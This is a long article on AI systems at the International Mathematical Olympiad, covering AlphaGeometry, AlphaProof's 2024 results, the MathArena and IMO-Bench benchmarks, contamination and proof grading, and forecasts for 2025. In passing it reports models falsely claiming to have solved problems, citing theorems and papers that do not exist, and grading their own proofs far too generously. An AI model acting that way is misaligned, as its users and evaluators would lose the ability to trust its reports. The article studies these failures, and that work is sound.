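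AlphaGeometry divides this work between two programs. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules about angles, lengths, circles and similar triangles to the known facts until it proves the goal or can deduce nothing new. If it gets stuck, a language model proposes another point, and the engine starts again with that point added to the diagram. The system tries many proposals in parallel. A useless point wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because the engine carries out all the deductions.

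Few geometry proofs existed in a form the model could learn from, so the researchers made their own. They generated nearly a billion random diagrams, used the engine to deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs relied on points that were not needed to state the conclusion, and the model learned from these proofs which points to add. The process produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with added points.

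AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. Its engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. GPT-4, writing whole proofs in words, solved none.

The jury member had imagined a different method, in which software turns the diagram into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues tested the best-known version, Wu's method, and it solved only ten problems with a limit of 48 hours per problem. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) came within four problems of AlphaGeometry using classical methods and no language model. They solved 27 by adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) later reported that adding points at random was enough to solve 25. Search seems to work well on olympiad geometry,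 with or without much machine learning.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that attempted the 2024 IMO paper. Its formal language could express 88 per cent of the IMO geometry problems since 2000, up from 66 per cent. On a set of 25 hard problems, the new engine cut the average running time from about 20 minutes to under four seconds. The system ran several searches at once, and these shared the facts they proved. It solved 42 of 50 test problems, and its language could not express six of the eight it failed to solve.

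### Proof as a game against Lean

AlphaProof worked on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and wrote its proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which DeepMind published over a year after the contest, explains how the system was adapted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved. A move is a "tactic", an instruction for Lean to carry out a step, and the system wins when Lean accepts the finished proof.

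A neural network takes the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses both outputs to decide which sequences of tactics to explore further. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the system must prove all of them, so the search favours the part that looks hardest.

AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. This required many different problems to practise on, so the team had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million problems into Lean, often in several ways, which gave 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they were still statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.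 Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the successes.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to learn during the test. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. It solved 33 per cent with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and 58 per cent with an average of 500 chip-days per problem. With the larger budget it solved 76 per cent of the number theory problems and 73 per cent of the algebra, but only 20 per cent of the combinatorics.

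### The result, problem by problem

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Two former IMO gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions by the contest's rules and gave each full marks. Gowers also has a Fields Medal, and Myers had chaired that year's problem selection committee.

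| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | 5 | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| P2 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| P3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Not solved | – |
| P4 | Geometry | 10 | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| P5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Not solved | – |
| P6 | Algebra | 40 | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

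Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced on 25 July a total of 28 points, one below the gold threshold of 29. The team had thought AlphaProof might earn one point on P3 by proving an intermediate result, and let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress.

Four of the non-geometry problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones with searches of up to ten minutes. It disproved 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for P1 and 98 per cent for P2, but only 7 per cent for P6. The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems, so a missing answer doesn't explain the failure on P5.

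AlphaGeometry 2's proof of P4 relied on one added point. The problem asks for a proof that two angles in a complicated diagram sum to 180°. One of them involves the midpoints of two sides and the centre of the inscribed circle, which are hard to relate by angles alone, so contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line from B through that centre, chosen so that angle AEB is 90°. This created pairs of similar triangles that connected the two angles.

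P2 also depended on one idea. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The idea is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. For some arbitrarily large n, both expressions are multiples of ab + 1, so the eventual common divisor is too. For other large n, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 must divide both a + 1 and b + 1, which is possible only if a = b = 1. AlphaProof found this idea, and its argument largely matches one of the official solutions.

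The systems solved everything except combinatorics, so a problem's subject explains the results better than its difficulty does. A single difficulty ceiling cannot describe the results, because AlphaProof solved a problem that Chen rates 40 and failed on one that Chen rates 35.

The success rates on past problems give a rough idea of how much the paper mattered. If one treats them as probabilities, and uses AlphaGeometry 2's 84 per cent for geometry, the expected number solved on the 2024 paper is

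2 × 0.73 + 0.76 + 2 × 0.20 + 0.84 ≈ 3.5.

Replacing one combinatorics problem with a geometry problem raises the expected number of problems solved to about 4.1. The calculation ignores difficulty, and the systems did slightly better than it predicts for the actual contest. They were still a little unlucky with the selection of problems, since by Epoch AI's count only three of the previous ten contests had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as P5.

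### Two ways to solve P6

Only five contestants fully solved P6. It concerns functions f that take a rational number (a fraction or whole number) and return another. For every x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or else

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the greatest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2.

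People usually begin by proving general properties of f. It is fairly easy to show that f never takes the same value twice. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) must be 0. Next, set y = −f(x). The first equation becomes f(x + f(−f(x))) = 0, and the second becomes 0 = x + f(−f(x)). Since f is zero only at zero, both lead to the same conclusion:

f(−f(x)) = −x.

The awkward "or" is gone. Replacing x by −x gives f(−f(−x)) = x, which the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, a formal version of an official solution, describes as a key observation. It means that f has an inverse, and that f(x) + f(−x) is the difference between f(x) and the inverse function at x. A harder argument then shows that this difference can take at most one value other than 0. The last step is to find a function for which f(x) + f(−x) takes two values. Rounding x down and then subtracting its fractional part works,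 because the sum is 0 when x is a whole number and −2 when it isn't.

AlphaProof did almost none of this. Burnham examined its proof in a blog post, *AlphaProof and the IMO*, written before the 2025 contest, and found no general results about f. The proof repeatedly substitutes expressions into the given condition. The "or" in that condition keeps creating new cases, and the proof works through them until none is left. None of the seven solutions in the official guide for markers resembles it.

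AlphaProof's training may have encouraged this. Burnham suspected that the system received a reward for any correct proof, however tedious. The later paper shows that shorter proofs did receive higher rewards, because each tactic subtracted one point. But when a proof split into parts, only the longest part counted. A proof with fifty short cases could therefore score as well as a proof with one, if none of the fifty was longer than that one. The researchers chose this rule to encourage the system to split goals evenly, but it would also have kept the penalty for case analysis low.

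### Two problems with nothing to substitute into

The sequence in P3 begins with any finite list of positive whole numbers. Each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, with a 1 in every even position. Contestants had to prove that, for any starting list, either the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle.

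The problem has no equation to manipulate. One former contestant's solution has six main steps, each needing its own proof. Two of these steps show that 1 appears infinitely often and that the sequence eventually alternates between small and large numbers. Solvers also tend to invent a diagram to keep track of the counts. Burnham thought that inventing this structure was part of the creativity the problem required, even if the final proof could omit it.

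P5, the snail problem, has no formulas either. On its first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. If that monster isn't at the edge, the snail can go around it on the left or the right and step back into the column beneath it, which has no other monsters. The two detours use different cells of the third row, and that row has only one monster, so at least one detour is safe. Three attempts are therefore enough, although a monster at the edge requires a different, staircase-shaped route. Two attempts are not enough, because the snail may hit a monster in the first cell it enters in the second row, and then again in the third.

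In a Lean forum thread started by Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, one participant was surprised that combinatorics had been the weak subject. The participant thought computers should have an advantage there because they can simulate games and count small cases. Eric Wieser, who had worked on AlphaProof, replied that simulation can suggest a strategy but can't prove that it works unless it covers every possible response by the opponent. In the snail problem, the monsters can be arranged in 2023! ways, a number with more than 5,800 digits.

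It's less certain that a lack of creativity caused both failures. P5 was also very hard to write in Lean, because the formal version has to define an attempt, what the snail knows after it, and a strategy that turns this knowledge into the next attempt. DeepMind's experts did not manage it on the first day. Both problems were in combinatorics, and in a test on 50 IMO problems, the automatic translator that supplied AlphaProof's training problems translated 81 per cent of the algebra correctly at the first try but only 33 per cent of the combinatorics. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on.

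Lean can't be the whole explanation, though. Burnham gave P5 in ordinary language to o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, 100 times, and it failed every time. With a hint about ab + 1, the same model proved P2. AlphaProof's low success rate on 77 older combinatorics problems is better evidence of a weakness than two failures in one contest, but it doesn't show how much Lean contributed.

### How much did the P6 proof show?

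Burnham found the P6 proof disappointing, though he said he was suspicious of his own reaction to such an impressive headline result. He argued that most interesting mathematics can't be done by working through cases, so being able to do this matters little outside contests. A mathematician learns almost nothing about why a statement is true from a proof that checks every case. If a system can solve hard problems only when they allow this approach, solving one is poor evidence that it can solve the next.

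The Lean users who read the proofs on the day were more impressed, though they found the proofs ugly. Floris van Doorn noticed that the P2 proof opens with a pointless induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and was amazed that a system that took such steps could still reach a solution. Kevin Lacker thought a student who submitted such a proof would deserve full points, because it was completely valid, though strange. Another participant said that researchers often want to know whether a small statement is true before building on it, and that reliable confirmation would help them even if nobody could follow the proof.

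Besides checking cases, solving P6 required the system to choose useful substitutions from infinitely many, and a complete solution needs an example of a function with two values. Earlier AI systems could typically solve only a few of the easiest IMO problems.

The proof's elegance doesn't affect a forecast of the number of problems solved, because a solution only has to be valid, and this one earned seven points. Burnham's criticism does matter for the next forecast. A forecaster who knew only that AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 might expect it to solve most problems up to that level. One who had read the proof would expect this mainly in algebra, and less in combinatorics. Burnham's own forecasts for 2025 depended on this distinction.

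### From leak to announcement

Prices on Manifold's market about the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet began to rise before the official news. Someone posted a comment with an article, since retracted, which said that DeepMind had reached silver-medal level. The site shows a rise of 20 percentage points beside that comment and another of 30 points beside the link to the announcement of 25 July. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international*, gave the price soon afterwards as 69 per cent. If the two rises did not overlap, traders had put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at about 20 per cent before the leak.

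On 2 August Metaculus opened its question about a publicly available LLM. After 21 people had answered, the median date was 1 December 2025, and the middle half of the probability ran from June 2025 to September 2026. That implies roughly even odds of success at the 2025 contest. This was a bold forecast, because DeepMind's result had come from two specialised systems that the public couldn't use.

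Much of the argument was about time. On the day of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that took three days could claim a silver medal, and said that the students would also have solved more problems in three days. The LessWrong commenter expected the computing time to fall quickly, and Burnham thought that engineers could usually speed up a system once it worked. But Christiano's terms, which he spelled out on Manifold in 2025, required a system to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, so the bet would not have been settled even if DeepMind had scored the one additional point it needed for gold in 2024.

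By the time Christiano posted those terms, the market had fallen back. A snapshot from before the July 2025 contest shows 45 per cent. Christiano wrote there that he had thought an LLM very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He had given AI a better chance on P1 and P4, geometry, inequalities in three variables, equations for unknown functions, and equations in whole numbers. He thought this matched the 2024 results well, and estimated that the problems on his list were enough for gold in 10 to 20 per cent of years.

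## 2025: benchmarks built from fresh problems and graded proofs

DeepMind's 2024 systems were specialised, but by early 2025 general-purpose LLMs also looked like candidates for an IMO medal. Developers had begun to train "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and these did very well on final-answer contests. In tests by the MathArena team, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 87 per cent of the 2025 AIME questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the top 1 per cent of human contestants. But it averaged only 0.9 points out of 42 on the USAMO that March. A student with the same AIME result would have been expected to get a respectable USAMO score, since students qualify for the USAMO through contests such as the AIME.

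### Rewarded for the answer

Much of the gap comes from training. Developers have a reasoning model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that end in the correct answer. A program can check an answer instantly, so developers can do this with huge numbers of problems. But the program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer guessed from a pattern in five small cases earns the same reward as one backed by a proof.

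This habit doesn't lower a model's score on the AIME. But even if every problem on an IMO paper asked for an answer, a model that guessed all six correctly and proved none would score at most 6 points out of 42.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) made the first careful measurement of the gap in *Proof or Bluff?*, which tested reasoning models on the 2025 USAMO. The researchers gave the models the problems within hours of the contest, which took place on 19 and 20 March. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus pointed out that this left virtually no chance of a leak into the training data.

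Each model wrote four solutions to each problem, following instructions that asked for a full proof and warned that skipped steps would lower the grade. Four judges marked the solutions from 0 to 7, with two marking each solution independently. All four had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the judges wrote their own from solutions posted on AoPS. They also practised on three problems from 2024.

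Petrov and colleagues published the first results on 27 March, and all six models averaged under 5 per cent. The researchers added five more models over the following weeks, and four did much better. The table shows each model's average points over the four attempts and the total cost of those attempts.

| Model | P1 | P4 | Total out of 42 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | $0.91 |
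| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | $6.23 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | $2.03 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | $228.15 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | $1.11 |

Almost all the points came from P1 and P4, the two easiest problems. The seven weaker models produced 168 solutions between them, and only one, by xAI's Grok 3 on P1, earned full marks.

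### How the proofs failed

The judges classified the first serious mistake in each failed solution as faulty logic, an unproved assumption, a hopeless strategy (which they called a failure of creativity), or an error in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. The models were generally good at calculation.

An attempt at P2 by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 illustrates a logical error. The problem concerns a polynomial P with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than the degree of P, every factor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

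Suppose instead that all the roots are real, and pick any k + 1 of them. Leaving out one root at a time gives k + 1 different factors of degree k. Each has a zero coefficient, but the first and last coefficients can't be zero, so there are only k − 1 places for it. Two of the factors must therefore have a zero coefficient in the same place. Comparing them shows that their common part has two neighbouring zero coefficients, which is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are real, distinct and nonzero.

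Claude also compared two factors with a zero in the same place and correctly deduced that a coefficient of the common part would have to be zero. It then claimed that "continuing this logic" would make all the coefficients zero, which doesn't follow. The idea was correct, but the few lines needed to complete the proof were the hard part of the problem.

Other mistakes came more directly from training on short answers. The task in P5 is to find all whole numbers k with a certain property, and the answer is every even number. QwQ, a small Chinese model, found this answer, then wrote that the problem "requires a boxed answer" and gave 2. Google's Flash-Thinking checked only one of the polynomials covered by P2 and concluded that the result held for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems and papers that the judges couldn't find.

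Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success; the only exceptions were two attempts by o3 on P2. This mattered for forecasts because a developer can get reliable results from an unreliable model by running it many times, but only if there is a way to identify the good attempts.

Models solved P4, the geometry problem, in 9 of 44 attempts. All nine solutions used long algebraic calculations and no geometric ideas. Petrov and colleagues found this worrying, since such calculations rarely work on harder problems. It also gave forecasters more evidence that models could earn geometry points by brute-force calculation, as the jury member had predicted in 2022.

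### From under 5 per cent to a solved P2

The best score rose from 5 to 30 per cent in about ten weeks. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved P2, which Chen rates 30. None of the eleven models in *Proof or Bluff?* had averaged more than half a point on it. Burnham had written in March that o3-mini and similar models already had much of what they needed to solve P2 and several other problems, and that small improvements might be enough. In a later article for Epoch AI, Burnham treated Deep Think's solution as that potential being fulfilled.

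Petrov and colleagues had been more pessimistic, concluding that existing training methods might be insufficient for work that needs such logical precision and that substantial advances would be necessary. Their measurements were sound, but a low score on one date is weak evidence of how fast the score will rise. Steinhardt's forecasters had made a similar mistake with the MATH benchmark.

The rise is also hard to interpret because solutions to the USAMO problems were online from late March, so a model released in May could have been trained on them. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest USAMO score in the table, 30 per cent, but it got only 2.9 points, or 7 per cent, on the new IMO problems in July, even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each. That fall is a reason to discount the earlier score, although the IMO problems may have suited the model less well.

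### How MathArena works

The USAMO test was part of MathArena, which aims to test models on problems too new for them to have seen. By autumn 2025, the MathArena team had run more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven sources. Four were final-answer contests, including the AIME. The others were the USAMO, the IMO and Project Euler, a website of problems that people solve by writing programs.

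When a contest ends, the team copies the problems and checks them for typing errors. It runs each model with the developer's recommended settings and doesn't tune them, since tuning would let information about the test leak into the result. Each model answers every question four times, and its score is the average. The leaderboard shows a warning beside any model released after the contest.

For final-answer problems, the model puts its answer in a box. A program converts that answer into a mathematical expression and tests whether it equals the correct one, so 1/2 and 0.5 are treated as the same answer. A second model makes the same comparison independently, and a person looks at every case where the program and the second model disagree. These checks matter because a few formatting errors could change the ranking in a contest of 30 questions.

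Proofs need human judges, who grade them as they did for the USAMO. P1 of that contest is an example of how they divide the seven points. The problem is to show that, in a certain number system, all the digits of nᵏ become large as n grows. A solution gets one point for finding a formula that gives each digit, three for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, two for bounding it, and one for choosing a large enough n and finishing the argument.

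Running the models is fairly cheap. The MathArena team spent about $2,000 on the experiments in its 2025 paper. Much of the difficulty is finding people who can mark proofs, so MathArena covered few proof contests.

### Looking for contamination

The MathArena team also measured how much scores on older contests overstate models' ability. A model might do better on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one because the 2024 questions were easier, so the team used human scores to correct for difficulty. For example, a model that scores at the 90th percentile of students on the 2025 exam should also score at about the 90th percentile on the 2024 exam if the 2024 problems were not in its training data.

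Most models beat this prediction by 10 to 20 percentage points, and an early version of QwQ beat it by nearly 60. The same comparison for HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, showed much smaller differences, perhaps because fewer of its problems appear in training data. A forecast extrapolated from 2024 AIME scores would therefore have started too high.

Even new contests can overlap with material already online. The team searched the internet and found problems closely resembling eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem comes down to finding the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, a question someone had already asked on Quora. Most of the eight were easy, and the team doesn't think the overlap affected the overall results.

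### What six problems can establish

MathArena gives each average score a margin of error, using the standard formula for a proportion:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

Here p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of answers. On the 2025 AIME, o4-mini answered each of the 30 questions four times and got 91.7 per cent of the 120 answers right, so the margin is 4.9 percentage points.

The formula treats four attempts at one problem as if they were attempts at four different problems. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model did on this exam. But a forecaster is predicting how it will do on the next one, and must allow for the fact that this year's problems may have happened to suit it.

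Take again the imaginary system with a 95 per cent chance of solving an easy problem, 60 per cent for a medium one and 10 per cent for a hard one. Suppose a paper consists of six problems drawn at random from equal numbers of each type. The variance of the system's average score, measured in problems solved, is

6 × (B + W/m),

where m is the number of attempts per problem. B measures how much the chances differ from problem to problem and is 0.122 here. W measures how much luck there is in a single attempt, and is 0.126. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.22 problems with one attempt and 0.96 with four. With unlimited attempts it is still 0.85. The formula for a proportion, with N = 24, would give 0.61.

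Extra attempts average out the luck in each attempt, but the score still depends on which problems were chosen. IMO scores are somewhat more predictable than scores on randomly drawn problems, because the IMO usually has two problems at each difficulty level.

A single attempt at a single paper is even weaker evidence. If a system solves five of six problems, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from 36 to 99.6 per cent. If it solves none, its success rate could still be 39 per cent, because a system with that rate would fail all six problems about one time in twenty.

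Six problems are enough to reveal large differences between models. To compare two models, Petrov and colleagues randomly swapped the models' scores on the same problems many times and counted how often the swaps produced a gap as large as the real one. The test separated the four best models from nearly all the others. It couldn't rank those four, although the first had 12.6 points and the fourth had 8.0. One complete proof of a fresh problem also shows that a system can sometimes solve a problem of that kind.

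### IMO-Bench

Google DeepMind built a larger test while preparing for the 2025 IMO and published it that November. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 final-answer problems, 100 from each of the four IMO subjects. IMO-ProofBench has 60 proof problems, half of them basic and half advanced. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 solutions graded by human experts.

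The answer problems come from old contests, so the researchers disguised them. They turned an Austrian problem about three positive numbers into one about the greatest perimeter of a triangle. In an American problem, they replaced the letter n with 25, which makes a pattern harder to guess, and added an irrelevant set and function. Every model did worse on the disguised problems than on the originals.

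The 30 advanced proof problems form five complete papers in the style of the IMO. IMO medallists wrote 18 of the problems for the benchmark. Six more are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and the other six are the unchanged 2025 USAMO problems.

The results confirm that a model's score on final answers is a poor guide to how well it writes proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 68 per cent on the answer set and 11 per cent on the advanced proofs. Grok 4 scored 73 and 19 per cent. The version of Deep Think that DeepMind entered for the IMO scored 80 and 66 per cent. Its lead over the best model from another company was seven points on answers and more than 40 on proofs. On the answer set, 12 of the 13 models scored lowest in combinatorics.

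The scores also varied with the source of the problems.

| Model | Novel problems | Altered IMO 2024 | USAMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (heavy) | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |
| o3 | 15.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| Deep Think (IMO version) | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |

Luong and colleagues suspect that some models had overfitted, learning particular problems at the expense of general skill. Grok 4 (heavy), which they tested in July, is the clearest case. Its score on the novel problems counts three unanswered ones as zero, but leaving those out raises it only to about 13 per cent. The USAMO paper may also have been easier than the others.

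Deep Think's even scores are less reassuring than they look because the benchmark, according to DeepMind, played a crucial role in developing the model. The MathArena team considers it a form of contamination to choose between models by their benchmark scores, even if the problems never enter the training data. The 18 new problems were fresh for the other companies' models, but DeepMind had used them to guide Deep Think's development.

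Scores can also depend heavily on how a test is run. On the same six USAMO problems, o3 averaged 22 per cent over four attempts in *Proof or Bluff?* and scored 52 per cent here, where each model seems to have had one attempt. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 30 per cent to zero. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that drop, because the model had earned full marks on P1 in all four of its *Proof or Bluff?* attempts. The prompts, settings or marking probably differed in some way that neither paper explains.

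### Can a model mark proofs?

If models could mark proofs reliably, benchmarks could include hundreds of proofs, but the first attempts went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking, and asked them to grade the USAMO proofs. The model o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9. Grades from o4-mini were closest to the human grades, but they were too high by about 8.5 points on average for OpenAI's models and by 2.8 for the others.

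DeepMind's automatic grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better. It also receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, its average scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on the basic proofs and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 systems that DeepMind developed during its IMO work, the correlation was 0.87.

These figures are averages over 30 problems, so random marking errors largely cancel out. Marking individual proofs is harder. On IMO-GradingBench, models see only the problem and a solution, which they classify as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model agreed with the human grade 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Luong and colleagues also found that their own grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional proofs, the kind AlphaProof produced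 for P6 in 2024.

Human markers disagree too. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct USAMO solutions to make 48 flawed ones, and had two experts mark them. The experts gave the same mark on 58 per cent of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85 per cent. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

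Counting solved problems requires knowing only whether each proof is complete. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested how well models judge this on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, giving each model a correct proof and a marking scheme. Three cheap models agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as often as two of the strongest models, at as little as a hundredth of the cost. But nobody has a reference solution for a new kind of proof, and a single wrong decision at an IMO changes the count by one.

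### Choosing evidence for a forecast

A benchmark is of little use for forecasting if its problems are all too easy or all too hard, even if it is fresh and carefully marked. In the spring of 2025 the AIME was too easy for the best models and most of the USAMO was too hard, so a model could improve a great deal without changing either score much. The basic half of IMO-ProofBench fills part of this gap. Models scored between 12 and 89 per cent on it, and o3 scored 55 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on the advanced half.

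Repeated attempts help forecasters only if the results for each attempt are public. On P4 of the USAMO, o4-mini averaged 1.8 points, which could come from one perfect proof and three zeros, or from four attempts that each earned a little partial credit. With one perfect proof in four, the model has roughly a one in four chance of solving the problem, and at least one of 32 attempts would almost certainly succeed. With only partial credit, it might never succeed. MathArena publishes every solution with the judges' notes, so forecasters can check which happened. They can also sort the results by subject and MOHS rating, and read the failed proofs to see how close they came.

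Forecasters also need to check that the procedure stayed the same. For the July 2025 IMO, the MathArena team had each model write 32 proofs for each problem and pick one through a knockout tournament that the model itself judged. A human judge who looked at some of the raw proofs guessed that scores would have been below 10 per cent without this selection. A trend line through the March and July scores would therefore combine the effects of better models and a better scaffold.

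*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena has retired all its olympiad contests because of saturation and contamination. An earlier version of the paper gives GPT-5.5's score on the 2026 USAMO as 98 per cent. MathArena now takes questions from new research papers, replaces its final-answer questions every month and drops each set after three months. One of its tests gives models false statements to prove. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses, whereas the models of March 2025 had claimed success almost every time.

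None of these later tests was available to people forecasting results at the July 2025 IMO. DeepMind could follow its own systems' progress on IMO-Bench, but outsiders had to rely mainly on MathArena's scores, the published proofs and Google's announcement about one USAMO problem.

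## Before the July 2025 contest: forecasts conditional on the kind of problem

By the summer of 2025, DeepMind's 2024 results and the USAMO scores had given forecasters enough evidence to make forecasts that depended on the kinds of problems on the exam, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had not done. A forecaster could estimate how well a system would do on each kind of problem, look up how often each kind had appeared in past contests, and combine the two.

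### Six chances and an unknown paper

Suppose a system has a chance p₁ of solving P1, p₂ of solving P2, and so on. The expected number of problems solved is

E = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + p₆.

Each chance depends on the problem's subject, its difficulty and its style, meaning the kind of work a solution needs, such as long calculation or a new idea. Nobody outside the contest knows these in advance, so the forecaster works out E for each kind of paper the Jury might choose and takes an average, with more weight on the commoner kinds. The chance of a gold medal works the same way. It is the sum, over all kinds of paper, of

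P(this kind of paper) × P(gold, given this kind of paper).

The second factor is a conditional forecast. It is worth publishing separately because readers can pick the forecast that applies once they have seen the problems.

The formula for E holds even if success on one problem makes success on another more likely. The chance of a very high or very low count does depend on such links. Take two problems that a system has an even chance of solving. It will solve one on average. If the two results are independent, it solves both 25 per cent of the time. If a single unknown skill decides both, it solves both half the time and neither the other half. In general, the variance of the count is

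Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of problems, and the covariance cᵢⱼ is the chance of solving both problems minus pᵢpⱼ. In the example, the covariance is 0 in the independent case and 0.25 in the other, which doubles the variance from 0.5 to 1.

For an AI system at the IMO, most of these links are positive, mainly because forecasters don't know how good the system is. If a developer has privately made a large improvement, the system's chance of solving each of the six problems is higher than outsiders think. The system's habits also matter, since a model that skips steps can lose marks on every problem.

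The choice of problems can also help a system that is good at geometry and bad at combinatorics. The Jury has only two places for very hard problems, so a hard geometry problem gives the system a better chance at one of them and leaves less room for hard combinatorics. Chen rated a geometry problem at 35 or more in four of the ten contests from 2015 to 2024, and none of those four had two combinatorics problems rated that high.

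### Burnham's forecasts

Shortly before the contest on 15 and 16 July, Greg Burnham published four forecasts in an article for Epoch AI. "AlphaProof" here includes AlphaGeometry 2.

| System | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Gold medal | 70% |
| AlphaProof | Impressively creative work | 5% |
| At least one LLM | Three problems solved | 60% |
| Any LLM | A creative solution, or any solution to P3 or P6 | 5% |

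The first two rows are consistent because Burnham thought AlphaProof could win an IMO gold medal without the creativity that one usually indicates. Almost all of the 70 per cent came from contests with at most one hard combinatorics problem, where the system could grind out solutions to the other five. Eight of the previous ten contests had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three, including 2024, had two as hard as the snail problem.

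Chen's ratings allow a rough check on Burnham's 70 per cent. A system that solved all the algebra, geometry and number theory, but only those combinatorics problems that Chen rates 25 or lower, would have solved four problems in 2024, the same four that DeepMind's systems solved. Over the ten contests from 2015 to 2024, it would have solved four problems three times, five problems five times and all six twice. It would therefore have solved at least five problems in seven of the ten years, which agrees with Burnham's figure, though his article doesn't derive it this way.

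But the imaginary system is better than AlphaProof was in 2024. On old problems, AlphaProof had solved about three-quarters of the algebra and number theory, even with a very large computing budget. A system with a 75 per cent chance on each of three such problems would solve all three 42 per cent of the time, if the results are independent. It could sometimes fail on one and still win gold, because four solutions had been enough in three of the ten years. Even so, 70 per cent makes sense only if AlphaProof had improved a good deal in a year.

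Burnham had little public evidence that it had. Google had said almost nothing about AlphaProof since the 2024 contest, and had not announced results on the USAMO or on the Putnam, the leading US university contest. Burnham found this surprising, and thought Google might have lost interest in the project or found further progress too expensive or impossible.

### Creativity as a forecast

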